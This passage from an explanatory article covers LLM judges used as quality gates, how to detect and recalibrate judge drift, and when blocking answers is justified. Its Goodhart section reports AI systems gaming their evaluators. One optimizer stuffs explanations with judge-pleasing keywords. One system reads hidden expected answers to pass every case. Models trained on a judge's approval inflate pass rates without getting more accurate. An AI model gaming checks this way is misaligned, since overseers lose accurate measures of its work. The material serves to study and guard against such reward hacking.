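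Two of the triggers also suit research proposals better than a typical gate. Most answers from a good assistant have a faithfulness score of 1, so a judge that works properly could easily give more than half of them the same score. If the shop's gate normally blocks 8% of answers, a new judge that blocked nothing would change only 8% of decisions, which is below the 10% trigger. The shop could avoid both problems by including many bad answers among its anchors and setting its own limits.

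About 24 anchors were enough to diagnose healthy judges, provided the set deliberately included sound and flawed examples. When Zhang and Yang drew eight anchors at random, 62% of the draws lacked the examples needed for the first question. Results near a trigger need checking on more anchors. For example, the GPT versions disagreed on 6 of 48 anchors (12.5%), and two fewer disagreements would not have triggered recalibration.

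### What recalibration recovered

The simplest recalibration converts old scores into new ones with a straight line:

new score ≈ γ × old score + δ

Here γ (gamma) stretches or shrinks the scale and δ (delta) shifts it. A gate that used a threshold of t with the old judge would use γ × t + δ with the new one.

Zhang and Yang fitted this formula to 24 anchors. Their target, set in advance, was to remove at least two thirds of the average gap on other proposals, and the formula missed this target for both Qwen and Gemma. On Qwen, it overshot, replacing a gap of 0.18 standard deviations with one of 0.20 in the opposite direction. On Gemma, the old judge had scored all the anchors between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to estimate γ. The resulting formula turned an old score of 7 into 5.8 and an old score of 5 into 0.8.

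With a more representative sample of 80 proposals, drawn at random from the pool, the formula typically removed 81% of the gap in the average on Qwen and met the two-thirds target in 77% of draws. On Gemma, it typically removed 25% of the gap and met the target in 23% of draws. The order of the proposals changed on Gemma, and no formula based on the old score alone can reproduce such a change.

Even on Qwen, recalibrating with a straight line only slightly reduced the average error in predicting a proposal's new score, from 0.833 points to 0.811. On Gemma, all five formulas that Zhang and Yang tried made the error larger.

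Recalibration did more for GPT. Fitting a flexible curve to the anchors reduced disagreement over decisions at the cut-off from 33% to 19% of the pool. Zhang and Yang calculated this after their planned analysis.

*LLM Judges as Raters* found a similar limit when it corrected judges to match human marks. At a pass mark of 600, one severe judge wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Correcting its average with 100 human-marked essays reduced this to 10%, but the judge then wrongly passed 16%, so 26% of the decisions were still wrong. The correction worked much better for averages. One change in judge version would have looked like a 133-point decline in students' writing, and correcting each version separately removed almost all of that apparent decline.

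If a gate has enough stored labels, it's better to skip the conversion. The shop can rescore its 1,000 labelled answers with the new judge, group them by score and choose a new threshold from the costs, as it did originally. This works even if the new judge ranks the answers differently, because it doesn't use the old scores. The shop still has to check whether the new judge separates good answers from bad ones well enough.

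### Detecting a silent change

A team can run these tests only if it knows about the change. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues looked for unannounced changes at 189 model endpoints, the addresses where applications send their requests. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the model's probabilities for its first output token. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models hosted by various companies and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider they contacted gave details of a change, so the count is an estimate.

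Monitoring one endpoint this way costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, supplied the probabilities it needs. For the others, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the output, so that even a tiny change in the model can visibly change the output. They also cite infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks.

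In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeat a fixed set of prompts every few hours and compare the distributions of replies. One hosting company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers when the researchers' system raised an alarm.

These methods detect changes in a model's output, but they don't measure whether its scores have changed. A hardware switch, for example, might change the output but leave every gate decision the same. The methods are best used as a lightweight check for when to rescore the anchors.

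### Li's method for assigning the cause

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) monitors the judge and the product at the same time and gives one of three verdicts: no change, a changed judge or a worse product.

The first monitor uses anchors. After every fifth live answer, for example, the software picks an anchor at random and sends it to the current judge. With scores between 0 and 1, it computes

g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

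If the two scores are equal, g is 0.5. A stricter judge lowers g. Before monitoring starts, Li averages g over all the anchors. We call this average q₀.

The software then updates an e-process, a running measure of evidence that a team may check as often as it likes. It works like a gambler's bankroll. The gambler starts with 1 and repeatedly bets that the judge has changed. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the bankroll has no tendency to grow. If the judge has changed, it tends to grow with each bet. For a stricter judge, the update rule is

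new evidence = old evidence × (1 + λ × (q₀ − g))

where λ (lambda) is the size of the bet. The software sets λ from earlier anchors only, so the current result can't influence its own bet. A second e-process with the sign reversed looks for a more lenient judge.

Suppose q₀ is 0.5 and a new judge scores every anchor 0.2 lower, so g falls to 0.4. With λ at 1, each anchor multiplies the evidence by 1.1. The evidence passes 20 after 32 anchors, or 160 live answers. Real scores vary from anchor to anchor, so reaching that point would normally take longer.

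If the judge hasn't changed, the chance that one of these e-processes ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. With one process for each direction, the total risk of a false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts. Li's main test scored five qualities in both directions, which made ten processes, so it needed a limit of 100 for the same overall risk.

With ordinary significance tests, the chance of a false alarm grows with repeated checks. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent checks. Checks on overlapping data aren't independent, but their false alarms also accumulate.

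The second monitor tracks live quality by topic and raises an alarm when the average falls more than 0.05 below its normal level. To save money, Li scores every answer with a cheap judge and only a sample with a strong one. A stricter strong judge can set off the quality alarm even if the product is fine, so the method waits before assigning a cause. If the anchor alarm comes before the quality alarm, or within a waiting window after it, the method attributes the quality alarm to a changed judge. Otherwise, it attributes the alarm to a worse product. For example, with a window of 300 answers and a quality alarm at answer 1,000, the method would attribute the alarm to the judge if an anchor alarm came at answer 1,200.

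### What Li found

Li tested the method on two datasets with human ratings, HelpSteer2 for assistant replies and TL;DR for summaries. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300. The main set-up used 200 anchors and rescored one after every fifth item.

In the first test, the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07. The method detected the change in all 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and in 50 of 60 on TL;DR, typically after about 500 items. It never attributed the change to the product, but this was an easy test because a more lenient judge can't make the product look worse.

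The harder test kept the same model but gave it a stricter prompt that told it to choose the lower score when in doubt. With a waiting window of 300 items, Li counts 110 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and all 120 on TL;DR as correct. A window of 50 reduced the HelpSteer2 count to 91. In half of these runs the product also got worse, and Li counts "changed judge" as correct there too. A team that gets this verdict should therefore recheck the product after recalibrating the judge.

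The method was less reliable at finding faults in the product. When only the product got worse, the method was correct in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR, and most of its errors were missed faults.

Repeated z-tests, a common kind of significance test, did much worse on the same anchor scores, raising false alarms in 75% of the unchanged streams on HelpSteer2 and 67% on TL;DR. A classical detector that Li calibrated to avoid false alarms found the change to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 8% of runs on HelpSteer2.

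With too few anchors, the method misattributed a change in the judge to the product. Li simulated a large drop in the judge's scores and used 50 anchors, rescoring one after every twentieth item, with a window of 50. Although only the judge had changed, the method attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR. The quality monitor, which relied on the changed judge, raised its alarm long before the anchors did. With 200 anchors and the faster schedule, the errors fell to 0 on HelpSteer2 and 5 on TL;DR.

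In Li's tests with the stricter prompt and a short window, verdicts wrongly blaming the product rose from 3% to 33% as the strong judge scored more of the live items, up to 30% of them. A gate's judge scores every answer, so its quality monitor would probably alert even sooner, and the shop would need a longer window or more frequent anchor checks than Li used.

### Costs and limits

Li's main set-up cost about 64% as much as scoring every item with the strong judge. A gate already calls the judge on every answer, so the anchors would add one call for every five answers. For the shop, that is 2,000 extra calls a month, or about $3 at Li's price of $0.00156 per call. Labelling 200 anchors would cost far more.

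The delay may matter more than the price. The shop handles about 330 answers a day, so a change that takes 500 answers to detect would go unnoticed for a day and a half. After a sudden jump in blocks, the shop should rescore all 200 anchors at once and compare the new scores with the stored ones, rather than wait for the e-process. Continuous monitoring is more useful for changes nobody notices, such as a judge that becomes more lenient and blocks fewer answers.

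Anchor labels also become outdated when the standard changes. If the shop decides that its assistant may add general advice that isn't in the policy, some of the old labels will be wrong, and people will have to relabel the anchors and calculate a new baseline. Li's anchors also combine all topics, so the method is slower to detect a judge that has changed on only one.

The streams were simulated from existing datasets, and each change was sudden. Because the scores were stored, an unchanged judge always gave an anchor exactly the same score. A live judge's scores vary between runs, so a baseline from a single run would be slightly off and the false-alarm limit would hold only approximately. Scoring each anchor several times at the start would reduce this error.

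The block rate can also rise because an unchanged judge makes more mistakes on new questions, such as those about tents. Fixed anchors can't reveal this because the judge's scores on the old shoe questions stay the same, so Li's method would attribute the rise to the product. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) call this judge drift too, although the judge hasn't changed.

To recognize this case, the shop needs labels for new answers as well as the rescored anchors:

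| Anchor scores | New answers labelled by people | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | As good as before | Changed scorer |
| Unchanged | More bad answers | Worse product |
| Unchanged | As good as before, but the judge rejects more good ones | New kinds of questions |
| Changed | More bad answers | Both the scorer and the product |

When new kinds of cases appear, Kleinkop and colleagues use recent human ratings to rewrite the judge's prompt. In tests on online-shopping conversations, this restored the judge's agreement with people after the mix of cases changed, but no single rewriting method or schedule worked best everywhere. The tests had human ratings for every reply, which a live shop would not have. Rewriting the prompt also changes the scorer, so the shop would have to rescore its anchors and recheck its threshold.

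## What happens when a system is tuned to pass the score?

Scores can change because of new software, new judges or new kinds of questions, but also because developers tune the system to raise them. Once a gate blocks answers, developers have a good reason to do this, because every block leaves a customer without an answer. According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

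A simple model shows why. Treat an answer's score as its real quality plus the scorer's error:

score = quality + error

Choosing answers with high scores favours good answers, but it also favours answers that the scorer overrates. If quality and the scorer's error follow independent bell curves with the same spread, choosing answers whose scores are 0.10 higher on average improves their quality by only 0.05. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an error that is the same for every answer does no harm of this kind, because it doesn't affect which answer scores highest. The harm is greatest when the system can easily produce more of whatever the scorer overrates.

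Companies tune systems to a score in four main ways: they regenerate an answer until a version passes, rewrite the prompt, train the model on the score, or reward their teams for a high pass rate. Regeneration affects one answer at a time and finds only answers the model would sometimes write anyway. A new prompt or a retrained model affects every later answer.

### Cheap ways to pass

Each kind of score has a weakness that costs less to exploit than writing a better answer:

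| Score | Cheap way to raise it | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 against the retrieved passages | Copy the passages | Pages of policy instead of an answer |
| Faithfulness ratio | Add safe claims from the source, or make no claims at all | A padded answer or a refusal |
| LLM judge's rating | Write more, sound confident, or use the rubric's vocabulary | An answer that reads better but may be no more accurate |

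In the shoe shop's example, copying all 300 retrieved words would give a perfect F1 of 1, compared with 0.08 for quoting only the right sentence. Adding safe claims can also help an answer pass because they dilute a false one, as the opening hours did for the promise of free return shipping.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) cites research showing that judges favour longer answers and that both people and models can prefer a convincing answer to a correct one. A program that searches for higher scores can find these weaknesses without anyone intending it. Some people also manipulate judges deliberately, so a gate exposed to hostile users needs separate security testing.

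### Retrying until an answer passes

When a gate blocks an answer, the simplest response is to ask the model again. The system then returns the first answer that passes the gate, whether or not it is right.

Suppose a customer asks a question that the assistant always gets wrong, perhaps because the relevant page is missing from the search index. The gate passes a bad answer 20% of the time. With one attempt, the customer has a 20% chance of seeing a bad answer. With five independent attempts, the chance is

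1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67

On questions like this, retrying cuts the share of customers the gate protects from 80% to 33%. With ten attempts, the share falls to 11%.

The attempts may not be independent. If the model always wrote the same wrong answer and the judge always scored it the same, retrying would change nothing. But judges are noisy, so even an identical answer can pass eventually. If an answer's scores average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.05, it has a 16% chance of reaching a threshold of 0.8 on each try and a 58% chance of reaching it at least once in five tries.

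Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for models that are sometimes right. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, τ (tau) the chance that the gate passes a correct answer, and f the chance that it passes a wrong one. The chance that an attempt is correct and passes is a = τp. The chance that it passes at all is s = τp + f(1 − p). With up to N attempts, the customer gets a correct answer with probability

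(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

More attempts bring the second factor closer to 1 but leave the first unchanged, so a/s is a ceiling that no number of retries can exceed. With the shop's gate, where τ is 0.95 and f is 0.2, the formula gives:

| Chance that an attempt is right | Correct answer shown, 1 attempt | Wrong answer shown, 1 attempt | Correct answer shown, 5 attempts | Wrong answer shown, 5 attempts |
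|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 67% |
| 20% | 19% | 16% | 48% | 40% |
| 50% | 48% | 10% | 81% | 17% |
| 90% | 86% | 2% | 98% | 2% |

The effect on the shop therefore depends on where its 400 bad answers a month come from. They could be spread evenly, with a 4% chance of error on every question, or they could all come from 400 questions that the assistant always gets wrong:

| | No retries | Five attempts, errors spread evenly | Five attempts, errors on 400 questions |
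|---|---|---|---|
| False blocks | 480 | 0 | 0 |
| Missed failures | 80 | 87 | 269 |
| Monthly cost | €1,600 | €696 | €2,152 |

Retrying removes nearly all the false blocks, whether errors are spread evenly or concentrated. It saves money when errors are spread evenly, even though slightly more bad answers get through, but it costs more than not retrying when errors are concentrated.

Iyengar's data suggest that failures are often concentrated on particular problems. A small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, attempted 128 problems from a maths benchmark and was correct 27% of the time on average. If the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have produced at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

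The same wrong answers also tend to fool several judges. On another maths test, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight LLM judges, so a second judge often repeats the first one's mistake. Iyengar also shows that extra votes lower the ceiling if they raise the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. The shop's gate already passes 95% of good answers, so more votes can multiply that rate by at most about 1.05. If they raised the acceptance rate of bad answers from 20% to 22%, a factor of 1.1, the ceiling would fall. With real judges, extra votes met this condition on the maths test but not on a set of science questions.

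Retrying also has limited benefit when a program does the checking. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write code until it passed a basic set of tests, then ran a much fuller set. They gave one point for correct code and deducted points for code that passed only the basic tests. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even though extra attempts carried no penalty. When the deduction was more than one point, the best number for some weak models was zero.

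Some systems generate several answers and show the one with the highest score. Zhou tested this on 120 coding problems, with 16 candidate programs for each and the same small model as writer and judge. For a single candidate, the judge's approval rate was 20 percentage points above the share of programs that passed hidden tests. For the highest-rated of the 16, the gap was 59 points, although the share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

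### Tuning prompts against the metric

In prompt optimization, a program repeatedly rewrites the instructions given to a model, runs the model on test questions and keeps the version with the highest score. The model then uses those instructions for every customer, so anything in them that raises the judge's score without improving the answers will affect all customers.

Evaluation libraries can include tools for tuning a system to their own metrics. According to DeepEval's 2025 changelog, version 3.7.4 added GEPA, an optimizer that improves prompts "against goldens and metrics" (goldens are test cases), along with three other optimizers. A team can therefore tune its assistant with the same faithfulness metric it later uses to block answers.

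*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an optimizer that tuned a system for reviewing legal contracts. One judge checked whether the system's explanations matched those of human reviewers, and it gave heavy weight to certain keywords. The optimizer added an instruction to open every explanation with a standard passage full of those keywords. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at finding faulty clauses.

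Optimizers can also exploit faults in the surrounding software. In another of Wahi's cases, an optimizer meant to improve a judge replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, so the software recorded a default of 3 out of 5 for each one. Because 3 was close to the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the optimizer selected the broken prompt. In a third case, an incorrect label led the optimizer to delete correct tax rules from a prompt.

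This is one engineer's account of production systems with 9 to 100 test cases each, so it shows that these failures happen but not how often. *PrefPO* (2026), a paper on another optimizer, calls such behaviour "prompt hacking" and finds that it can lower response quality in ways the target metric doesn't capture.

Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*. They used open questions from Swiss law exams, 300 for tuning and 2,541 for the final test. Four models answered the questions, and an optimizer rewrote each model's prompt over six rounds, using feedback from either a lenient or a strict judge. When the same judge marked the final test, scores rose by 2.79 to 6.74 points out of 100.

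The team then scored the answers with the judge it hadn't used to tune the prompts. Prompts tuned with the lenient judge gained 3.50 to 12.06 points under the strict judge, while prompts tuned with the strict judge gained 1.00 to 5.77 points under the lenient one. The strict judge's feedback had produced narrower prompts, with rules about particular articles of Swiss law that would help with few other questions.

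All the prompts scored better with a judge that wasn't used to tune them, so the gains can't all come from one judge's quirks. They could still come from preferences that both judges share. Elganayni and colleagues reviewed only the ten questions with the largest score gains and found the new answers more detailed and legally plausible. Every improved answer was also longer. The ten most successful cases can't show how much of the average gain came from better legal reasoning and how much from length.

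### Training on the score

Training changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Gao and colleagues studied this in 2023 using reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences. Wahi recounts that continued training can keep raising the reward model's score while an independent measure of quality falls.

Zhou ran a similar test with an LLM judge and grade-school maths problems. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each training question and then judged them itself. Training made the model more likely to write the answers it had accepted and less likely to write those it had rejected. Meanwhile, Zhou compared the model's final answers with the correct ones, which the model never saw, even when judging.

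After two rounds of tuning, the judge passed 94% of answers to 1,319 new questions, up from 72%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the pass rate did not inflate and accuracy rose by about three points, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's approval.

Other judges also accepted more of the wrong answers. Zhou formed a panel of three judges, built on models from different companies, that accepted an answer only if all three judges did. The share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 44% to 65% on average over three runs. Training against the panel raised that share to 73% on a smaller test. A fourth judge, which had no role in the training, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to accepting 85%.

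Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning step by step. The gap between pass rate and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so the maximum gap is smaller for a more accurate model. When the model was allowed to reason, accuracy was about 84% and the gap was only 9 points. For a shop assistant that is right 96% of the time, the gap could be at most 4 points.

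That limit is less reassuring for a gate, because the gate exists to stop those 4%. In the run with reasoning, the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training. If the shop's gate accepted the same share, it would miss 216 of the 400 bad answers a month instead of 80.

In a 128-question test, a judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. It accepted 1% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two. The shop could likewise have its judge answer the customer's question from the retrieved passages before reading the assistant's reply. But the method works only if the judge can solve the problem, and it made the smallest judge worse on the coding task. Zhou also tested it only where answers have a definite result to compare, so its value for open-ended replies is unknown.

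### Revising with the judge's feedback

A system can send the judge's criticisms back to the model and ask for a revision instead of a fresh attempt. In 2024, Pan and colleagues had a model repeatedly revise essays using its own evaluations, and the model's scores drifted away from human scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) cites that result and tests a case with exact answers.

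Kim had a model turn pictures of tables into web-page code. The same model, acting as a judge, scored each version from 0 to 100 and listed its errors, and the code was revised seven times. Kim also measured each version's accuracy from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the correct code. On 476 financial tables, average accuracy fell from 0.792 to 0.772, and 42% of the tables got worse while 24% improved. On 272 tables from other kinds of documents, average accuracy didn't change significantly.

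Some revisions were better than the originals, but the judge couldn't reliably identify them. On the financial tables, every method of choosing the version with the best judge score did worse than keeping the first version. On the other tables, the main judge's choices captured 20% to 28% of the possible improvement. The judge often gave two different versions the same score, and scoring the same version again could change the result.

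Kim repeated the process without the judge's criticisms on 99 of the financial tables, and the average loss was the same size, so the criticisms did not cause it. The more likely cause was the open-ended request to improve a table that was already mostly right. Telling the model to preserve the table's structure cut the share of severe losses on the financial tables from 3.6% to 0.8%, though it did not improve average accuracy. So the scores failed here because they gave too little information about which version was better, not because the model had learned to get higher scores from the judge.

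Zhang and Yang looked directly for signs that revisions were being tailored to the judge and found no moderate or large effect. They had a neutral model revise 40 research proposals over six rounds, using a judge's feedback. For 20 of the proposals, they also made comparison versions using general requests for improvement. New scores at the end were 0.30 standard deviations higher than at the start, so the gain was not just due to a lucky score. But judges from another model family rated the two kinds of revision almost the same, with the feedback versions only 0.06 standard deviations higher.

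Their bounds rule out a judge-specific gain of 0.26 standard deviations or more, but gains of 0.10 to 0.25 remain possible. A gain of that size could still weaken a gate. If tuning raised the scores of the shop's bad answers by 0.25 standard deviations without improving them, the catch rate would fall from 80% to 72% under the earlier bell-curve model, and the gate would miss 111 bad answers a month instead of 80.

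The result also covers only mild tuning. There were only six rounds, each call to the judge started without memory of earlier rounds, and no model was retrained. Other LLM judges, not people, assessed the final proposals. Comparing judges would miss an error that they all share, and judges from several families accepted Zhou's wrong answers. The two studies are compatible because a few rounds of feedback may do little harm even if training on thousands of verdicts can do a lot.

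### Teams rewarded for pass rates

Companies can also tune a product to the score through staff incentives. If a manager's bonus depends on the share of answers that pass the gate, the manager has a reason to make any change that raises that share, including changes that don't help customers.

Suppose 92% of the shop's answers pass, and the team finds that the gate blocks half of the answers to 1,000 questions a month on difficult topics. The team instructs the assistant to politely decline all 1,000. If the gate passes refusals because they contain no claims, the pass rate rises to 97%, but 500 customers a month who used to get an answer now get a refusal.

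A team could also lower the threshold, switch to a more lenient judge or remove a criterion that often fails. Any of these may be the right decision, as when a gate with too high a threshold blocks many good answers. But the pass rate rises either way, so the company can't tell from it whether the team fixed a fault or hid one. The team has less temptation to hide faults if people whose pay doesn't depend on the pass rate control the threshold and the judge, though it can still change the assistant itself.

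### Why passing stops being evidence

Even without tuning, a gate makes its score less informative, because every delivered answer has already passed. If the shop blocks answers that score below 0.8, its dashboard will show that all delivered answers score 0.8 or higher, however many are wrong. Retries hide the problem further, since an assistant that was always wrong would still get an answer past the shop's gate within five attempts 67% of the time. The pass rate on first attempts is more useful, so the software should record every attempt, not just the one it delivers.

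Customers can complain about a delivered answer, but they can't report that a blocked answer was right because they never see it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, where a decision determines which cases get a label. A bank has the same problem with loans because it learns whether approved borrowers repay, but not whether rejected applicants would have.

Two very different gates can look identical from the delivered answers alone:

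| | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers blocked | 320 | 0 |
| Good answers blocked | 480 | 800 |
| Bad answers delivered | 80 | 80 |
| Good answers delivered | 9,120 | 9,120 |

Gate A is the shop's usual gate. Gate B screens answers from a better assistant, which writes only 80 bad answers a month, and the gate catches none of them. Both gates block 800 answers and lead to the same complaints, but the shop should keep Gate A and switch off Gate B.

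The problem also affects later versions of the gate. If the shop trains a new judge on delivered answers and the complaints about them, the training data will contain none of the answers the old gate rejected, so the new judge's verdicts on such answers will be guesses.

### Measuring quality independently

To find out whether tuning has improved the answers, the shop needs a measure that isn't used in the tuning. Zhou's comparison with hidden correct answers is a good model. The shop could write a few hundred questions with known answers, send them through the live system and compare the share that passes the gate with the share that is correct. If the pass rate rises and accuracy doesn't, the system is only getting better at passing the judge.

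The expected answers must stay out of prompts, training data and any process that chooses between versions. In one of Wahi's tests, a system with access to stored results read the expected answers and passed all 47 cases. Without that access, it passed 68.1% of them. Wahi discovered the problem because one case was faulty and could not have been passed without seeing its expected answer. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

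Testing on new questions isn't enough if the same judge marks the answers. Wahi freezes part of each test set and hides it from the optimizer. On the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 visible cases and by 10.5 on the 19 hidden ones, which suggests that the optimizer hadn't simply memorized cases. But an opening passage full of keywords that raise the judge's scores would raise the pass rate on hidden cases too. A second LLM judge offers only limited protection, as Zhou's fourth judge showed. Known answers, exact checks by ordinary software and expert review are better, because their mistakes are less likely to match the judge's.

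People should also label random samples of both delivered and blocked answers, without seeing the score or the gate's decision. A small sample of blocked answers is enough. If the shop labels 200 of its 800 blocked answers and finds that 120 are good, then between about 53% and 67% of all its blocks are false.

Delivered answers need many more labels, because only about nine in a sample of 1,000 would be bad. Taking a new sample every month would make the estimate more precise, as long as the product and scorer stayed the same.

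To learn what customers would have done with blocked answers, which labelling can't show, the shop can release a small random share of them on subjects where a mistake does little harm, such as shoe sizes, but not on refunds. Suppose 600 of the 800 blocked answers are on such subjects and the software releases 5% of them at random. Customers would see 30 extra answers a month, 12 of them bad at the usual rate of 40%. Even if each bad answer costs the full €8, and each good one saves €2, the experiment would cost a net €60 a month.

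Each released answer then represents 20 similar blocked ones, and the shop can compare complaints and repeat questions between customers who got the answer and those who got the stock message. The software has to choose at random which answers to release. If staff picked answers that looked harmless, the gate's blocks would look more mistaken than they are.

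## When is blocking on such a score justified?

A team can measure how often its gate is wrong by labelling random samples of delivered and blocked answers. The team still has to decide whether the gate should block answers at all, and people who build or teach evaluation disagree about this.

### The dispute over reusing evaluators

TruLens and Weights & Biases treat a guardrail as an offline evaluator that runs before the user sees the answer. Both publish evaluation software, so they have an interest in making it look easy to use an evaluator as a guardrail. TruLens demonstrates this by blocking bomb-making instructions, and Weights & Biases by blocking unsafe content. These failures are easier to recognise than an unsupported claim, so a scorer that catches them may still miss an invented refund deadline. Weights & Biases also advises customers to keep guardrails fast and avoid heavy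 calls to outside services, which would rule out many hosted LLM judges.

Husain and Shankar (2025) take a much stricter view in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, advising teams almost never to block with a slow or non-deterministic judge. In *What's the difference between guardrails & evaluators?*, also on hamel.dev, they describe guardrails as checks that typically take a few milliseconds and look for clear-cut, serious failures, such as leaked personal data or invalid code. They think a slow judge might still be practical for the minority of borderline cases. They base their advice on experience and don't give error rates for it.

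In *Production Guardrails for AI*, Bhavsar takes a position between these two. Bhavsar warns that teams cause incidents when they switch from logging to blocking but keep the same judge and threshold, and recommends promoting only the best evaluators and running them on fast, specialized models. Bhavsar works for Galileo, which sells guardrails and small judge models of this kind. Cisco has since bought Galileo, and Splunk, a Cisco company, sells the product as Splunk Agent Observability.

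The warning is plausible, but Bhavsar's examples don't support it. A Chevrolet dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a car for $1, and a delivery company's chatbot swore at customers. Those companies lacked an effective gate, and none of the incidents Bhavsar lists began with a team switching a judge to blocking. A study by the security company Palo Alto Networks, which Bhavsar cites, is better evidence. It found that one platform's guardrails blocked 14% of harmless prompts, mostly requests to review code.

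Bhavsar's test for promoting an evaluator is too weak. It requires accuracy above 95%, a false-positive rate below 5% and stable scores. If 4% of the shoe shop's answers are bad, a gate that never blocks is 96% accurate, has no false positives and gives stable scores, so it passes. The test also needs a minimum catch rate. Elsewhere, Bhavsar defines the false-positive rate as the share of blocked requests that were acceptable and sets a target of 2%. By that definition, the shop's usual gate has a false-positive rate of 60%, although it blocks only 5% of good answers, so a team has to know which definition a target uses.

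### Fast judges and slow ones

Some judges are too slow for a chat window. OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* describes a guardrail that looks up a model's claims in the customer's documents. With the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, the check took a median of 7 seconds, and one check in 20 took more than 43 seconds. With GPT-5, the median was 34 seconds.

The check also made many mistakes. On a test set in which half the statements were bad, the default model had a precision of 0.789 when set to catch 90% of the bad statements, which means it also flagged about 24% of the good ones. At the same rates, the shop's 10,000 answers a month would lead to 360 correct blocks and about 2,310 false ones. Newer models may do better, but these figures support Husain and Shankar's caution.

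*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) shows that an LLM can be fast enough to check text in production. In the system it describes at Uber, a model checks each request to a customer-facing assistant and each response. The model decides whether the text falls within the assistant's job. A ride-booking assistant, for example, shouldn't give medical advice. The model writes only one token, allow or block, and about 93% of its input is the same every time, so the server can reuse its earlier work on that part. In load tests, 90% of calls took no more than about 61 milliseconds, excluding network delays. In production, the system blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate interactions and lets through fewer than 2% of those it should stop.

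These results are a good argument against a blanket ban on LLM judges, but a faithfulness gate couldn't easily copy the design. Much of the gate's input is retrieved passages that change with every question, so the server can reuse less of its earlier computation. Deciding whether a message is within an assistant's job is also a different task from checking every claim in it. Uber had to run the model on its own servers because hosted models from OpenAI and Anthropic didn't consistently meet its 100-millisecond limit. The system also rejects the 2.1% of prompts that are too long without scoring them, so a team copying it would have to decide what those users see.

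Precise instructions improved Uber's results. On the team's benchmark, a judge with only a general description of the assistant caught 57.3% of out-of-scope messages. With revised lists of permitted requests and responses, it caught 93.5%, while the false-block rate stayed just under 4%. The same lists guided the benchmark's labels, so the result is probably better than it would be on independent data.

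A fast check that always gives the same result can still be wrong. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) tested a guardrail that matches text patterns. On a deliberately difficult test set, 27% of its blocks were false and it missed 31% of violations. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports that a classifier not trained for the task wrongly flagged 85 of 238 legitimate questions that contained alarming words. One of these questions was whether posting radical slogans is a crime.

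The choice should therefore depend on measured errors and delay, whatever the type of scorer. Blocking is justified when people can label the failure consistently, the gate prevents more harm than it causes under the cost rule, and users can wait for the result. The team should also have checked that a milder action wouldn't prevent the same harm with fewer drawbacks.

### Alternatives to blocking

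| Action | Delay for the user | Main errors | Upkeep | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging only | None | Bad answers reach users | Labels for a sample | Problems the team can fix later |
| Shadow mode | None, if it runs in the background | Bad answers reach users during the test | Labels for flagged and passed answers | Testing a gate before it acts |
| Warning | Time for the check | Users ignore good warnings or distrust good answers | Same as for a blocking gate | Mistakes users can check themselves |
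| Regeneration | Time for a new answer and another check | A bad answer eventually passes | A limit on attempts and a log of each one | Random faults, such as broken formatting |
| Human review | Minutes to hours | Reviewers' mistakes and backlogs | Staff and written guidelines | Rare, costly mistakes when users can wait |
| Judge on borderline cases | Long for a few users | The first check is confidently wrong | Two scorers and their thresholds | Heavy traffic with a good, cheap first check |
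| Exact checks | Usually milliseconds | Failures outside the rules | Rule changes when the product changes | Format, permissions, amounts and dates |
| Trained classifier | Often a fraction of a second | Mistakes on new kinds of text | New labels and retraining | One common, stable failure |

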